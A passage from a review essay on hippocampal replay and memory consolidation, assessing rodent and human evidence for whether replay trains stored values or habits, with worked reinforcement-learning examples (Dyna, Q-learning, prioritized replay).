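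A system this slow would learn almost nothing from an event that happened once. Replay supplies the missing repetitions. Fiebig and Lansner (2014) repeat an earlier description of the hippocampus as a "training-trial-multiplier" in *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks*. Blakeman and Mareschal (2020) point out in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning* that DeepMind's deep Q-network uses its replay buffer in a similar way.

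### Memory loss after hippocampal damage

If memories move gradually to the neocortex, hippocampal damage should erase recent memories and spare old ones. This pattern is called temporally graded retrograde amnesia. In some severe human cases the loss extends back 15 years or more.

Two separate stores could produce a similar pattern without any transfer between them. Suppose each experience leaves a strong but short-lived trace in the hippocampus and a weak but lasting one in the neocortex. As the hippocampal trace faded, healthy animals would gradually lose their advantage over animals with hippocampal damage. But the damaged animals would never remember an old experience better than a recent one, because nothing would have strengthened the trace in the neocortex.

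In three experiments, animals with hippocampal damage remembered better if more time had passed between learning and the operation that caused the damage. Two of the experiments tested rats, one on a food preference learned from another rat and the other on fear of a place where they had received shocks. The third tested monkeys on choices between objects. Rats that had the operation within a day of learning performed at chance. The rats in the shock experiment lost their fear of the place but not of the tone that had signalled the shock, so the damage had not simply made them less fearful.

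The human evidence is harder to interpret. In one study, patients who had received electroconvulsive treatment for depression had trouble recalling television programmes from recent years, but depression might have kept them from forming proper memories of the programmes. The treatment may also have affected more than the hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers disputed whether the amnesia was graded.

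Later experiments found memories that seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently, so that damage affects old and recent ones equally. To explain this, multiple trace theory proposes that the most detailed parts of a memory always stay in the hippocampus, and contextual binding theory proposes the same for the links between an item and its context. Under the 1995 theory, details can remain unconsolidated if their hippocampal traces fade first. That would explain why people forget details, but not why recalling some old ones still requires the hippocampus.

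*A complementary systems account of word learning* (Davis and Gaskell, 2009) reviews evidence from healthy adults who learned invented words. Hippocampal responses changed during the first session, but neocortical responses came to resemble those to real words only after a night's consolidation. The new words also began to compete with similar-sounding words during recognition only after a delay.

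### Information that fits existing knowledge

In a series of experiments, rats learned to use the flavour they tasted in a start box to work out where to dig for food in a large arena. They needed several weeks to learn six pairs of flavours and places, but could then learn two new pairs from a single exposure to each. When experimenters removed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairs. Rats given new pairs in an unfamiliar arena did not learn them this quickly.

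The result seemed to contradict the claim that the neocortex must learn slowly. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland's 2016 review, *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, answered with an earlier simulation that used the same kind of network as the penguin example. After the network had learned about plants and animals, it was given a new item, either a typical bird or a bird that could swim but not fly. It learned about the typical bird quickly without disturbing its old knowledge, but the atypical bird took much longer and required interleaving. The learning rate was the same in both cases, but the typical bird produced larger changes in the connections because the network already had a structure that these changes could use.

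Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory so that how fast the neocortex learns depends on what it already knows, and only information that conflicts with this knowledge has to be learned slowly. The penguin simulation had tested only conflicting information. The hippocampus is still necessary at the start, since rats without one could not learn the new pairs even in the familiar arena. The hippocampus might replay an experience many times within minutes, so the neocortex may still be learning from many repetitions after a single exposure.

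Existing knowledge may also reduce how much the hippocampus has to store. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026) presents a model in which the hippocampus stores a conceptual summary of an event along with its surprising details, and the neocortex reconstructs the rest. The model's recollections drift towards what people would expect to have happened, as human recollections do.

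### When transfer should stop

The 1995 simulations trained the network on facts that were always true. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when experience is partly unpredictable. In their model, a "teacher", which represents the environment, turns 100 input signals into one output and adds random noise. A "notebook", which represents the hippocampus, stores 100 examples after seeing each one once. A "student", which represents the neocortex, starts with no knowledge and learns from examples that the notebook replays at random.

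Without noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions for new inputs. With moderate noise, its predictions improved at first and then became worse, even though its recall of the stored examples kept improving. The student had begun to overfit, learning the noise in those examples. When the noise was much stronger than the signal, even a little replay could make its predictions worse.

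A simplified case with a single connection illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the connection should have strength w, but the stored examples suggest w + e, where e is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². The student starts at 0, and replay moves it a fraction f of the way to the suggested strength. Its expected squared error is

(1 − f)²w² + f²σ²

The first term comes from what the student has not yet learned, and the second from the noise it has learned by mistake. The sum is smallest when

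f = w² / (w² + σ²)

This has the same form as the correction Oren and colleagues applied to uncertain advantages in AlphaZero. The table gives the expected error when σ² is 1.

| Relationship | No transfer | Best transfer | Full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (w = 2) | 4.00 | 0.80 (f = 0.8) | 1.00 |
| Weak (w = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.20 (f = 0.2) | 1.00 |

For the weak relationship, full transfer is four times as bad as no transfer. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating a relationship when further transfer would harm generalisation, and leaves the rest of the episode in the hippocampus. A girl who spends a day at a lake might consolidate the fact that strawberries taste sweet, but not that her father's shirt was the same colour as the strawberries. In this proposal, consolidation depends on how predictable the information is, not on how detailed or arbitrary it is.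 The name of France's capital is arbitrary, but it is the same every time, so it should consolidate fully. A relationship can also be unpredictable because the student does not receive all the relevant inputs, or because it is too complicated for the student to represent.

In the model, losing the notebook can produce both patterns of amnesia. Amnesia is graded for predictable experiences, because the student has gradually learned them, but old and recent memories of unpredictable experiences are lost equally. Nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of the tasks in earlier experiments, so their results don't test the theory, though it can explain them. The brain would also need a way to tell when to stop training the student. An engineer could hold back some examples and stop when the student's predictions for them got worse, but Sun and colleagues doubt that the brain sets memories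 aside like this.

Overfitting is worst when the number of stored examples equals the number of connections the student can adjust, as it did in the main simulation. This is also when replay has its largest advantage over seeing each example only once. With much more data, the student could learn well without a notebook.

Sleep seems to preserve some parts of a memory better than others. *Scientists shed new light on the mysterious memory-altering power of sleep* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which people who slept soon after a one-time event remembered the order of what happened better, even 15 months later, while many perceptual details faded. This is consistent with selective consolidation. But the order of what happens in a single event is not obviously more predictable than its details, so the finding doesn't favour Sun and colleagues' theory over its rivals.

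### Replay and interleaving during sleep

The theory requires the neocortex to be exposed to old knowledge along with new, but Kumaran and colleagues leave open where the old knowledge comes from. The hippocampus might replay other episodes that it still holds, or the neocortex might generate activity from the knowledge it already stores. Simulations suggest that sleep could provide this exposure. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, a 2022 study, training on a second task reduced accuracy on the first to 52 per cent, no better than chance. Either mixing the two tasks or adding periods of simulated sleep prevented this.

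Much of the hippocampus's replay occurs during ripples, which are brief bursts of synchronised activity. In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025), Chang, Tang and colleagues investigated whether old and new memories mix at random. They recorded from the hippocampus of sleeping mice and tracked their pupil size, which varies during non-REM sleep. The mice replayed recent experiences mainly when their pupils were small, and older ones mainly when their pupils were large. Interrupting ripples while the pupils were small impaired later recall of recent experiences, but interrupting them while the pupils were large had no effect on behaviour.

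Neuroscience News' *Pupil Dynamics During Sleep Reveal Brain's Memory-Saving Secrets* credits this separation with preventing catastrophic forgetting. The experiment shows only that replay in one phase helps recent memories. To show that the separation protects old ones, researchers would have to mix the two kinds of replay and find that old memories were impaired. The result also doesn't rule out interleaving, since the two phases alternate and the neocortex could still receive old and new memories in turn.

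*Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain* (2025) found two types of ripple. One type reactivates patterns from recent waking experience, which stay stable for about an hour. The other contains older patterns, which gradually change to incorporate the recent experience. This gradual change resembles the updating that the theory predicts, but the recordings came from the hippocampus, so they do not show that the neocortex learned anything.

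Evidence for that step is still incomplete. Activity in the hippocampus and neocortex is coordinated during sleep, and disrupting ripples impairs consolidation in rats. But according to *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*, a modelling study from 2026, nobody has yet shown that the cells storing one memory in different regions reactivate together with precise timing during sleep. Better recall after sleep is not enough to establish the step, because replay could improve recall by strengthening the traces in the hippocampus. Brain scans provide some evidence against this explanation. *Memory consolidation during sleep*, a review from 2025, describes a study in which the hippocampus was less active when people recalled face-location pairs learned the day before than when they recalled newly learned pairs.

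Even a complete transfer mechanism would not permanently remove interference. Fiebig and Lansner point out that a large, slow network eventually runs out of capacity unless it can also forget gradually.

### A teacher that remembers

In this theory, the hippocampus teaches the neocortex without deliberating. It reproduces what happened, including any bad decisions, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search supplies better choices than the network it trains would have made. The neocortex learns to predict one part of an experience from another, and it becomes better than the hippocampus at handling new cases because it combines many episodes.

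Through consolidation, the neocortex gains knowledge of the world, which in an agent that plans would belong to the model. A driver whose neocortex has learned the layout of a city still has to choose a route. Consolidation could therefore make search more accurate without making it unnecessary. Some skills may not need the hippocampus as a teacher at all, since *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* reports that they can be replayed without it.

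Hippocampal replay favours some experiences over others, which makes the hippocampus somewhat more like a planner. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* found that replay in sleeping rodents shifted towards the side of a maze where the reward had become larger. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that such weighting lets a rare but important event, such as an attack by a dog, influence the neocortex more than its frequency would justify. An animal's goals would then affect what it learns about the world, though this weighting doesn't involve comparing possible actions.

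Hippocampal replay also combines episodes, sometimes joining parts of different journeys into a shortcut the animal has never taken. The replayed shortcut is a possible experience, like those Dyna generates from its model, and it could train choices in the same way if replaying it changed the stored values of actions.

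## Does hippocampal replay train habits? Evidence from rodents

If hippocampal replay updates stored values as Dyna's simulated steps do, a rat could turn its knowledge of a maze into preferences while it rests, and later choose well without planning. This hypothesis makes four claims:

- The hippocampus replays experiences that are useful for learning which actions to prefer.
- This activity reaches regions that store values or action tendencies, such as the striatum.
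- It changes what those regions store.
- The animal later behaves differently as a result.

Most experiments have tested only one or two of these claims, often in different tasks and with recordings from different parts of the striatum.

### Forward and reverse replay

*Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*, a review of the field's first two decades, traces the discovery of replay to a 1989 experiment. Pavlides and Winson either let animals run through the place where a particular hippocampal cell fired or kept them out of it. Cells that had been active during exploration were more active in the sleep that followed. Later recordings from many cells at once showed that cells fired in the same order during sleep as they had on the track.

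Replay also happens while animals are awake. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* describes how Foster and Wilson recorded rats running back and forth between two rewards. When the rats paused, the cells tended to fire in reverse order, even after the first lap on a new track. In a later experiment on a straight track, 841 of 887 forward events occurred before a run, and 395 of 464 reverse events occurred after one.

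Mattar and Daw proposed an explanation for this pattern in 2018. They assumed that each replayed step updates the stored value of an action by the same rule Dyna uses. An animal has time for only some of the possible updates, so it should begin with the one that would add the most to its future reward. They showed that this increase in reward is the product of two quantities, gain and need.

Gain is the extra reward that the animal can expect on each visit to a state because the update has improved its policy there:

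Gain(s,a) = Σ [π′(b) − π(b)] Q′(s,b)

The replayed step is action a in state s, and the sum covers every action b available in that state. π and π′ are the probabilities of choosing b before and after the update, and Q′ is the stored value after the update. Suppose a rat always takes the path with the higher stored value, and the stored values are 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right. The table shows the gain from four possible updates.

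| Result of the update | Left | Right | New choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right is better than expected | 0.5 | 0.9 | Right | 0.4 |
| Left is worse than expected | 0.1 | 0.4 | Right | 0.3 |
| Left is better than expected | 0.9 | 0.4 | Left | 0 |
| Right is worse than expected | 0.5 | 0.1 | Left | 0 |

The last two updates correct a value by as much as 0.4, but the rat would go left anyway, so they earn it nothing.

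Need is the number of times the animal can expect to visit the state, with later visits counting for less:

Need(s) = Σ γⁱ Pr(the animal is in s after i steps)

With γ = 0.9, a junction that the rat will visit once, one step from now, has a need of 0.9. If the junction is ten steps away, its need is 0.35. An update with a gain of 0.2 at the nearer junction has a priority of 0.18, so it comes before an update at the farther junction with a gain of 0.4 and a priority of 0.14. Prioritized sweeping uses neither gain nor need.

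When a rat finds an unexpected reward at the end of a track, replaying the step that led to it has a large gain. Replaying the step before that then has a large gain, and so on back along the track, so replay runs in reverse, as in Dyna's corridor. It stays on the route the rat expects to run again because need is higher there. Before the next run, there is little left to gain from any single step, and need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay tends to run forwards. Each further step lets the rat improve its estimates for all the actions leading up to it. In simulations, agents that replayed in this order learned mazes faster than agents that replayed at random.

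The theory also explains why good and bad news affect replay differently. *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* reports that a larger reward at one end of a new track increased reverse replay there from 0.0019 to 0.0121 events per second. In an earlier experiment, removing the reward made reverse replay rarer, even though the removal was also a surprise. On a straight track the rat has nowhere better to go, so it gains little or nothing by learning that the reward has gone. After a shock, however, rats replay the path to the place where it happened, which could help them avoid that place.

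Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, say this kind of replay produces a model-free policy that the animal can easily follow later. But they point out that Mattar and Daw's agent treats its knowledge as complete, so its replay can only make better use of what it already knows. They extended the theory to an agent that also considers what it might learn. In one example, one option pays off 51 per cent of the time, and the other has an expected rate of 50 per cent but could be much better or worse. The original theory favours replaying the known option, but the extended theory favours the uncertain one, because trying it could reveal a higher rate.

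A more basic difficulty with Mattar and Daw's theory is that the brain would have to know how an update will change behaviour before deciding to make it. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026) consider this implausible in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*. The theory specifies which experience would be most useful to replay but not how the brain could find it.

### Replay of the option the rat avoids

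In one experiment, four rats chose between food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and water in the other. The experimenters restricted the rats' food on some days and their water on others. Hungry rats mostly ran to the food, but their replay shifted towards the arm with the water. Thirsty rats showed the opposite pattern. The shift was present before the rats entered the maze each day, and a session of running to the preferred side did not reverse it.

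If replay only strengthened the actions it contained, it would have worked against these rats' choices. Dyna can also learn from replaying a poor option, but need should be low for an arm that the rat is about to avoid, and nothing in the maze had changed to create a large gain. The replay may instead keep the memory of the neglected arm from fading. That would help a rat whose needs change from day to day, but it is a different purpose from improving the next choice.

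Zhou and colleagues explain such findings without any stored values. In their model, an animal associates each place with a context, a blend of the places it has recently visited. When the animal rests, one place becomes active and brings back its context, which activates the places that came just before or after it. A rat resting at the end of a track is likely to start with the last place and replay the run backwards, and a rat waiting at the start is likely to replay it forwards. Reward affects replay only because the animal forms stronger associations with places where something important happened.

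The model also makes recently practised places less likely to start a replay, so the animal does not keep rehearsing what it knows best. This produces the bias towards the neglected arm and matches an experiment in which rats did the same task over eight sessions. Their replay events became rarer and longer, but the proportion that ran backwards stayed about the same. Mattar and Daw's theory instead predicts that reverse replay declines more than forward replay.

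Zhou and colleagues used one set of parameters for all their simulations, but they compared the model with the data only qualitatively. Still, because the model reproduces the effects of reward and direction, these effects are only weak evidence that replay exists to train values. The striatum might nevertheless learn from replay, even if associations between places and contexts determine what the hippocampus replays.

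### Coordinated replay in the hippocampus and striatum

In *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025) recorded from the hippocampus and striatum of three rats during a maze task and for about two hours of rest before and after it. They recorded 617 cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and 1,406 in the ventral (lower) striatum, which helps represent expected rewards.

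To measure reactivation, the researchers calculated how strongly pairs of cells fired together. They tested how well the correlations during the task explained those during ripples afterwards, after accounting for correlations present before the task. As a control, they swapped the rest periods before and after the task. For pairs with one cell in each region, correlations during the task explained 9 per cent of the variance in the later correlations, compared with 4 per cent in the control. For pairs within the striatum, the figures were 32 and 10 per cent.

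This reactivation seems linked to reward. Of the 163 most strongly reactivated pairs across the two regions, 32 per cent included a striatal cell whose firing changed around the time of reward, compared with 14 per cent of the comparison pairs. Roscow and colleagues argue that the hippocampus probably drives the joint activity, because it sends connections to the ventral striatum and anatomists know of none in the other direction. Another region could also drive both.

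To change stored values by the standard learning rule, the striatum would also need an error signal, which dopamine could supply. *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience* found that activity in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a source of dopamine in the midbrain, followed hippocampal ripples by about 84 milliseconds. This happened while rats were quietly awake but not while they slept. Replay during sleep may therefore train the striatum in another way, or not train its values at all. However, other experiments show that dopamine contributes to consolidation between sessions.

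### Choices that fit replay of surprising outcomes

Roscow and colleagues also inferred rats' stored values from behaviour, because no one can read all of them directly. They trained six other rats on a three-armed maze whose arms gave sugar solution on 75, 50 and 25 per cent of visits. A rat that entered the same arm twice in a row received nothing the second time. After 15 daily sessions the researchers changed the best and worst arms to 87.5 and 12.5 per cent, and for the last two sessions they swapped those two percentages.

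The task separates reward from surprise. The table shows what a rat that had learned the original odds would experience, counting only the reward on the current visit.

| Chance of reward | Average reward | Average size of the prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Replay biased towards reward would mostly revisit the best arm, while replay biased towards prediction errors would mostly revisit the least predictable arm. After the swap, a rat that still expected the old odds would be off by 0.78 on average in each of the two changed arms, so error-biased replay would shift to those arms.

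The researchers fitted a Q-learning model to each rat's choices. They then added between 1 and 100 replayed trials after each session and compared four ways of selecting them. Choosing trials at random, or in proportion to the stored value of the action, did not improve the fit overall. Choosing the action with the largest recent errors did, even with a single replayed trial per session. Choosing actions in proportion to their errors also improved the fit, but not significantly. With 100 replayed trials, one of the two error-based methods gave the best fit for every rat. When the swap forced the rats to reverse their preferences, increasing the amount of random or reward-biased replay did not help the model adapt as quickly as they did.

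The error-based models had five adjustable parameters, compared with three for the model without replay, and extra parameters usually improve a fit. To check for this, Roscow and colleagues shuffled the order of the trials and fitted the models again. None of the replay methods improved the fit to the shuffled data, so the advantage seems to depend on the order in which the rats learned. But the researchers kept each rat's learning rate constant throughout training. A rat that learned more from surprising outcomes as they happened might make similar choices without replay.

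The recordings only partly support the modelling. Pairs with one cell in the hippocampus and one in the striatum were most active together as the rat approached an arm where it expected reward, so their reactivation seems to carry predictions of reward. The reactivated pairs became more active after a less expected reward, as an error signal should, only when both cells were in the striatum. Roscow and colleagues suggest that reactivation across the two regions may reinforce stored values and reactivation within the striatum may update them, but they did not observe either change.

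Their replay model works like the replay buffer in deep reinforcement learning, except that it replays surprising trials more often. If the model is right, replay could train the rats' values from remembered episodes, without any deliberation.

### Interrupting and rewarding replay

Researchers have tested whether replay affects behaviour by interrupting it. They detect a ripple as it begins and cut it short with a brief electrical pulse. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* notes that doing this during sleep impairs spatial learning. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* adds that prolonging ripples can improve performance.

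The effect of disrupting ripples depends on the task. In *Post-learning Hippocampal Replay Selectively Reinforces Spatial Memory for Highly Rewarded Locations*, animals already knew the maze well, and large rewards improved their memory only for the more demanding arrangements. Disrupting ripples after learning reduced this benefit. But *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* found that disruption had no effect when animals repeatedly had to learn new locations. One explanation is that awake replay contributes gradually to long-term memory and is not needed to remember a location for a short time.

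Even when disrupting replay impairs learning, the impairment doesn't show what the animal failed to store. A rat that performs badly afterwards might have a poorer map of the maze, which would impair its planning too.

De Lavilléon and colleagues did the reverse in 2015 by adding a reward to spontaneous activity during sleep. They identified a hippocampal cell that fired when a mouse was in a particular place. While the mouse slept, a computer detected each time the cell fired and immediately stimulated a reward pathway in its brain. When the mouse woke up, it headed for that place.

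This is strong evidence that activity in the sleeping hippocampus still represents places, and that pairing it with reward can change later behaviour. But the experimenters supplied the reward, so the result does not show that natural replay has the same effect. It also does not show that the mice had formed a habit. They could have learned that the place was rewarding and planned a route to it using an updated model. A devaluation test could help distinguish habit from planning.

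### Choosing now or learning for later

*Awake replay* (2025), a review of the rodent evidence, finds "only marginal evidence" that awake replay guides immediate decisions, for example by acting as a search that decides which way a rat goes at a junction. Such a search could affect behaviour without training anything. The review favours the view that replay lets animals learn, for later use, from experiences they are not having at the time, and that it marks memories that should have priority during sleep.

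The location of replay supports this conclusion. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* studied rats that had to avoid maze arms where they could receive a shock. Nearly all the replay events happened at the main reward site, where the experimenters kept each rat for ten seconds after a trial. Only two of the four rats had replay events just before entering an arm. In one rat, both events ran up a shock arm, but the rat then chose the safe arm. The other rat twice replayed a shock arm and then the safe arm, as if comparing them, but it had no choice of arm on those trials.

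There is also evidence on the other side. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, found that replay just before or after a run mostly concerned the rat's current route, and that its presence predicted how accurate later decisions were. During longer pauses, replay no longer favoured the current route. The link between replay and choice may also be temporary. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, replay while rats consumed a reward predicted their next choice on the day they began to update their memory of which side gave more reward. It did not predict their next choice on an earlier day, when the rewards had changed but the rats had not yet adjusted.

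Predicting a rat's choice from replay does not show that replay caused the choice, because the rat's intention to take a route could influence both. If the review is right, replay looks less like search at the moment of choice and more like Dyna's updates between choices. The training hypothesis requires such updates, but they could produce either a habit or better knowledge for future planning.

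### A skill that mice learn without the hippocampus

Habits depend more on the dorsolateral striatum than on the reward-responsive cells of the ventral striatum. Thompson and colleagues studied the dorsolateral striatum in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*. They trained mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order. Lights and intermediate rewards guided the mice at first, but the researchers gradually removed these until the mice had to produce the sequence from memory for a single reward at the end. This took an average of 1,942 trials.

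Mice with damage to the dorsolateral striatum could follow the lights but had trouble learning the sequence from memory. Performance also depended on what happened in this region between sessions. After some sessions, the researchers infused the region with a drug that interferes with changes at synapses. Mice that received the drug early in training fell back, on average, to the level they had reached a day earlier. Four consecutive daily infusions also impaired performance in trained mice.

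During sleep, striatal cells repeated the firing patterns that had accompanied parts of the sequence. These replays typically lasted 100 to 400 milliseconds, ran forwards more often than backwards, and were often faster than the original movement. Parts of the sequence that had frequently led to reward, or to mistakes, were more likely to recur. In an analysis of 23 sessions from ten mice, forward replay and replay by the cells most consistently involved in the task, but not the amount of replay, predicted faster and less variable movements with fewer errors the next day.

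The researchers destroyed the hippocampus on both sides in another group of mice before training. Seven of these mice learned as quickly as six controls and later performed just as well. Recordings from three mice with this damage showed that the striatum still replayed the sequence in the right order and over the same range of speeds. In intact mice, striatal replay became more frequent during hippocampal ripples, but most of it happened at other times.

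These results show that a mouse can learn this skill without hippocampal replay, and that the dorsolateral striatum can start and order its replay without the hippocampus. The hippocampus therefore does not train every stored action, but it may sometimes help. The damaged mice learned the whole task without a hippocampus, so other regions may have taken over something that it normally does, and a comparison of so few animals could miss a small contribution. Thompson and colleagues note that in other experiments the hippocampus did support consolidation of skills during sleep, perhaps because place or timing mattered more in those tasks. In still others, damage to the hippocampus made such learning easier.

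The findings are also compatible with those of Roscow and colleagues, who recorded from the ventral striatum in rats learning where to find reward. The hippocampus could help train the values of places while the dorsolateral striatum learns a practised sequence of movements by other means.

It is still uncertain whether striatal replay causes the improvement. The drug affected all activity and learning that depended on the same receptors, and the link between the content of replay and later performance is a correlation. Testing for causation would require interrupting striatal replay selectively, which is difficult because it has no reliable marker comparable to the hippocampal ripple. If striatal replay does train the skill, it appears to work by repeating what the mouse has already done, with no sign that it compares alternatives. It may resemble the value-free learner that Greenstreet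 and colleagues described, which strengthens whatever choices the animal makes regularly.

Thompson and colleagues did not devalue the reward, so their mice may have learned a precise skill that they would have stopped using once they no longer wanted the water. A direct test would be to interrupt ripples after each training session and then devalue the reward. If replay trains the habit, animals without normal ripples should remain sensitive to devaluation after an amount of practice that makes other animals insensitive. If they become insensitive just as quickly, reward and repetition are enough to form the habit.

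## Preferences that change during rest: evidence from people

Experimenters can teach people a task in separate pieces. A participant might learn first that a door leads to a room and later that the room contains money, without ever going through the door in between. Someone who then starts to prefer that door has combined the two facts. They may have done this by planning at the moment of choice, or earlier by updating a stored preference. Gershman, Markman and Otto designed a game to tell these possibilities apart.

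### A game in which planning should change nothing

In the game, a black screen offers two images, A and B. A pays 2 cents and leads to a green screen, while B pays 1 cent and leads to a blue one. The two images on the green screen pay 1 and 2 cents, and the two on the blue screen pay 10 and 25. Participants never play both steps for money in one go. Instead, they go through four phases:

1. They make 20 unpaid choices on the black screen and see which coloured screen follows.
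2. They make 20 paid choices on the black screen alone, and nearly all of them learn to prefer A.
3. They make 30 paid choices on the green and blue screens, which appear at random.
4. They make ten more choices on the black screen for money, but do not see what they have earned until later.

The experiment measures how much more often people choose B in the fourth phase than in the second.

An agent that applies the Q-learning rule only to real experience should not change its preference. It learns in the third phase that the blue screen gives high rewards, but the rule can pass this value back to B only if the agent chooses B and then arrives at the blue screen. A planner that understands the rules should not change its preference either, because only the black screen gives rewards in the fourth phase, and A still earns more there.

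Dyna, which trains cached values on simulated experience, predicts a switch to B. Suppose the stored values after the second phase are 2 for A and 1 for B, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. After the third phase, one simulated step for each image gives

Q(A) = 2 + 0.5 × [2 + 2 − 2] = 3

Q(B) = 1 + 0.5 × [1 + 25 − 1] = 13.5

The agent now prefers B. Its stored value for B is a single number, so it can't leave out the later 25 cents when they no longer count. The switch costs the agent a cent per choice, and this mistake distinguishes it from a correct planner.

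### The effects of mental load and rest

Gershman and colleagues ran several versions of the experiment with students at the University of Texas. Some participants also had to count high-pitched tones among low ones, a mental load meant to interfere with planning. The table shows how often each group chose B.

| Experiment | Group | Phase 2 | Phase 4 | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (119 people) | Load in phase 3 | 11% | 41% | 30 |
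| | No load | 12% | 56% | 44 |
| 2 (172 people) | Load in phase 3, 30 trials | 13% | 33% | 20 |
| | No load, 30 trials | 12% | 53% | 41 |
| | Load in phase 3, 50 trials | 10% | 54% | 44 |
| | No load, 50 trials | 11% | 45% | 34 |
| 3 (106 people) | Load in phase 3, no rest | 12% | 40% | 28 |
| | Load in phase 3, then rest | 11% | 54% | 43 |
| 4A (40 people) | Load in phase 4 | 12% | 46% | 34 |
| | No load | 17% | 55% | 38 |
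| 4B (92 people) | Load in phase 4 | 8% | 48% | 40 |
| | No load | 10% | 46% | 36 |

Every group moved towards B. In the first experiment, people who counted tones while learning the later rewards moved less. Among those who did not count, people with better working memory moved more. But counting also made the rewards harder to learn. On the coloured screens, people who counted chose the better image 70 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the others, so they may simply have known less about the rewards on the blue screen.

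The second experiment makes this explanation less likely. With 50 trials in the third phase, people who counted still chose less well on the coloured screens, but they moved towards B at least as much as people who did not count.

More trials also meant more time, so the third experiment added time without adding trials. Everyone counted tones in the third phase. One group then rested for three minutes before the final choices, sitting quietly and listening to a piano piece by Prokofiev. This group moved 43 points towards B, compared with 28 for the group that did not rest. Of the four experiments, this one supports Dyna most directly, because the participants received no new information during the rest.

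The evidence is not strong, however. The effects in the first and third experiments were barely statistically significant. The paper also reports 117 degrees of freedom for the test in the third experiment, which is impossible with 106 people. Recalculating from the published averages and standard errors gives nearly the same result, so the error probably does not affect the conclusion.

Gershman and colleagues reproduced the general pattern by simulating Dyna with one replayed step per trial under load and two without. They chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to the data.

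### Could participants have planned at the test?

At the start, the experimenters told participants to take the rewards on the next screen into account when choosing on the black screen. Before the fourth phase, they asked participants to use what they had learned over the whole experiment. Some may have concluded that the later rewards still counted, and so chosen B by ordinary planning, without a cached value. Load in the third phase could have reduced the effect by making the rewards harder to learn.

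The fourth experiment addressed this objection by moving the tones to the final choices. If people were planning at that point, counting the tones should have reduced their preference for B, but it made no significant difference. In version 4B, participants were also told that their earnings in this phase did not depend on second-stage choices. A statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no difference by about four to one in version 4A and five to one in version 4B.

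This is only a partial answer, because remembering that B leads to the screen with the quarters takes little planning, and counting tones may not have prevented it. A participant also needs to work this out only once, perhaps while reading the instructions, and can then repeat the choice ten times. Even the revised instructions were ambiguous, since someone could have understood that they would make no second choice but still have expected B's destination to matter.

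The differences between participants suggest the same thing. In the first experiment's no-load group, the published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points in how often people chose B. The maximum is 50 points, which would occur if half the group always chose A and half always chose B. Most participants therefore probably each chose one image nearly every time. Cached values could produce this pattern, but so could disagreement among participants about which rewards counted.

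Planning during the test cannot easily explain the effect of rest, because both groups in the third experiment had learned the rewards about equally well and faced the same final choices. But people could have used the three minutes to think about the game deliberately, which the tones had made difficult. They would still have formed a stored preference, but by remembering one conclusion instead of making many small updates to a cached value. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

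### Brain activity during rest

In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for replay during rest itself. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, to scan 24 people playing thieves searching buildings in four cities. In each building, going left or right from a starting picture led to one of two other pictures, where there was money to steal.

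Once participants had learned the best route, they saw only the second pictures for a while. In two cities the amounts of money changed so that the other first move became better, and in the other two the average amounts stayed the same. Participants had three 30-second rests during this stage and then made four choices at the starting picture without feedback. The later rewards counted in this task, so a planner would switch too.

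If the starting picture was a face, the second pictures were scenes, and vice versa. The researchers trained a program to recognise brain activity typical of each category, so they could look for signs of the starting picture during rest, when participants had not seen it since the first stage. In the cities where the money had changed, people with stronger signs of the starting picture were more likely to switch (a correlation of 0.54). The other cities showed no such relationship (−0.13).

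These signs were strongest in the first rest, soon after the amounts of money had changed. People whose brains responded more to surprising amounts also showed more replay later and changed their choices more. This roughly fits prioritized sweeping, which starts its updates from surprising changes in value.

With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8. The reviewers, whose comments appear with the article by Momennejad and colleagues, raised the possibility that people who are more engaged in a task may both think about it more during breaks and do better at it afterwards. They also noted that a sensible participant might take the return of the starting picture as a sign that the old rewards were back.

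Momennejad and colleagues argue that if engagement explained the correlation, it should also have appeared in the cities where the money stayed the same. But an engaged participant would have been right not to switch there, so this comparison does not rule engagement out. Better evidence against engagement is that signs of the second pictures did not significantly predict switching, but that correlation was 0.20, which is hard to distinguish from the original 0.54 in a group of 24.

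The scans also can't distinguish automatic replay from conscious thought, because someone lying in the scanner and wondering whether to go left or right next time would also bring the starting picture to mind. The scans don't show what the brain stored as a result, which could have been a new preference or better knowledge for planning.

### When replay at rest goes with inflexibility

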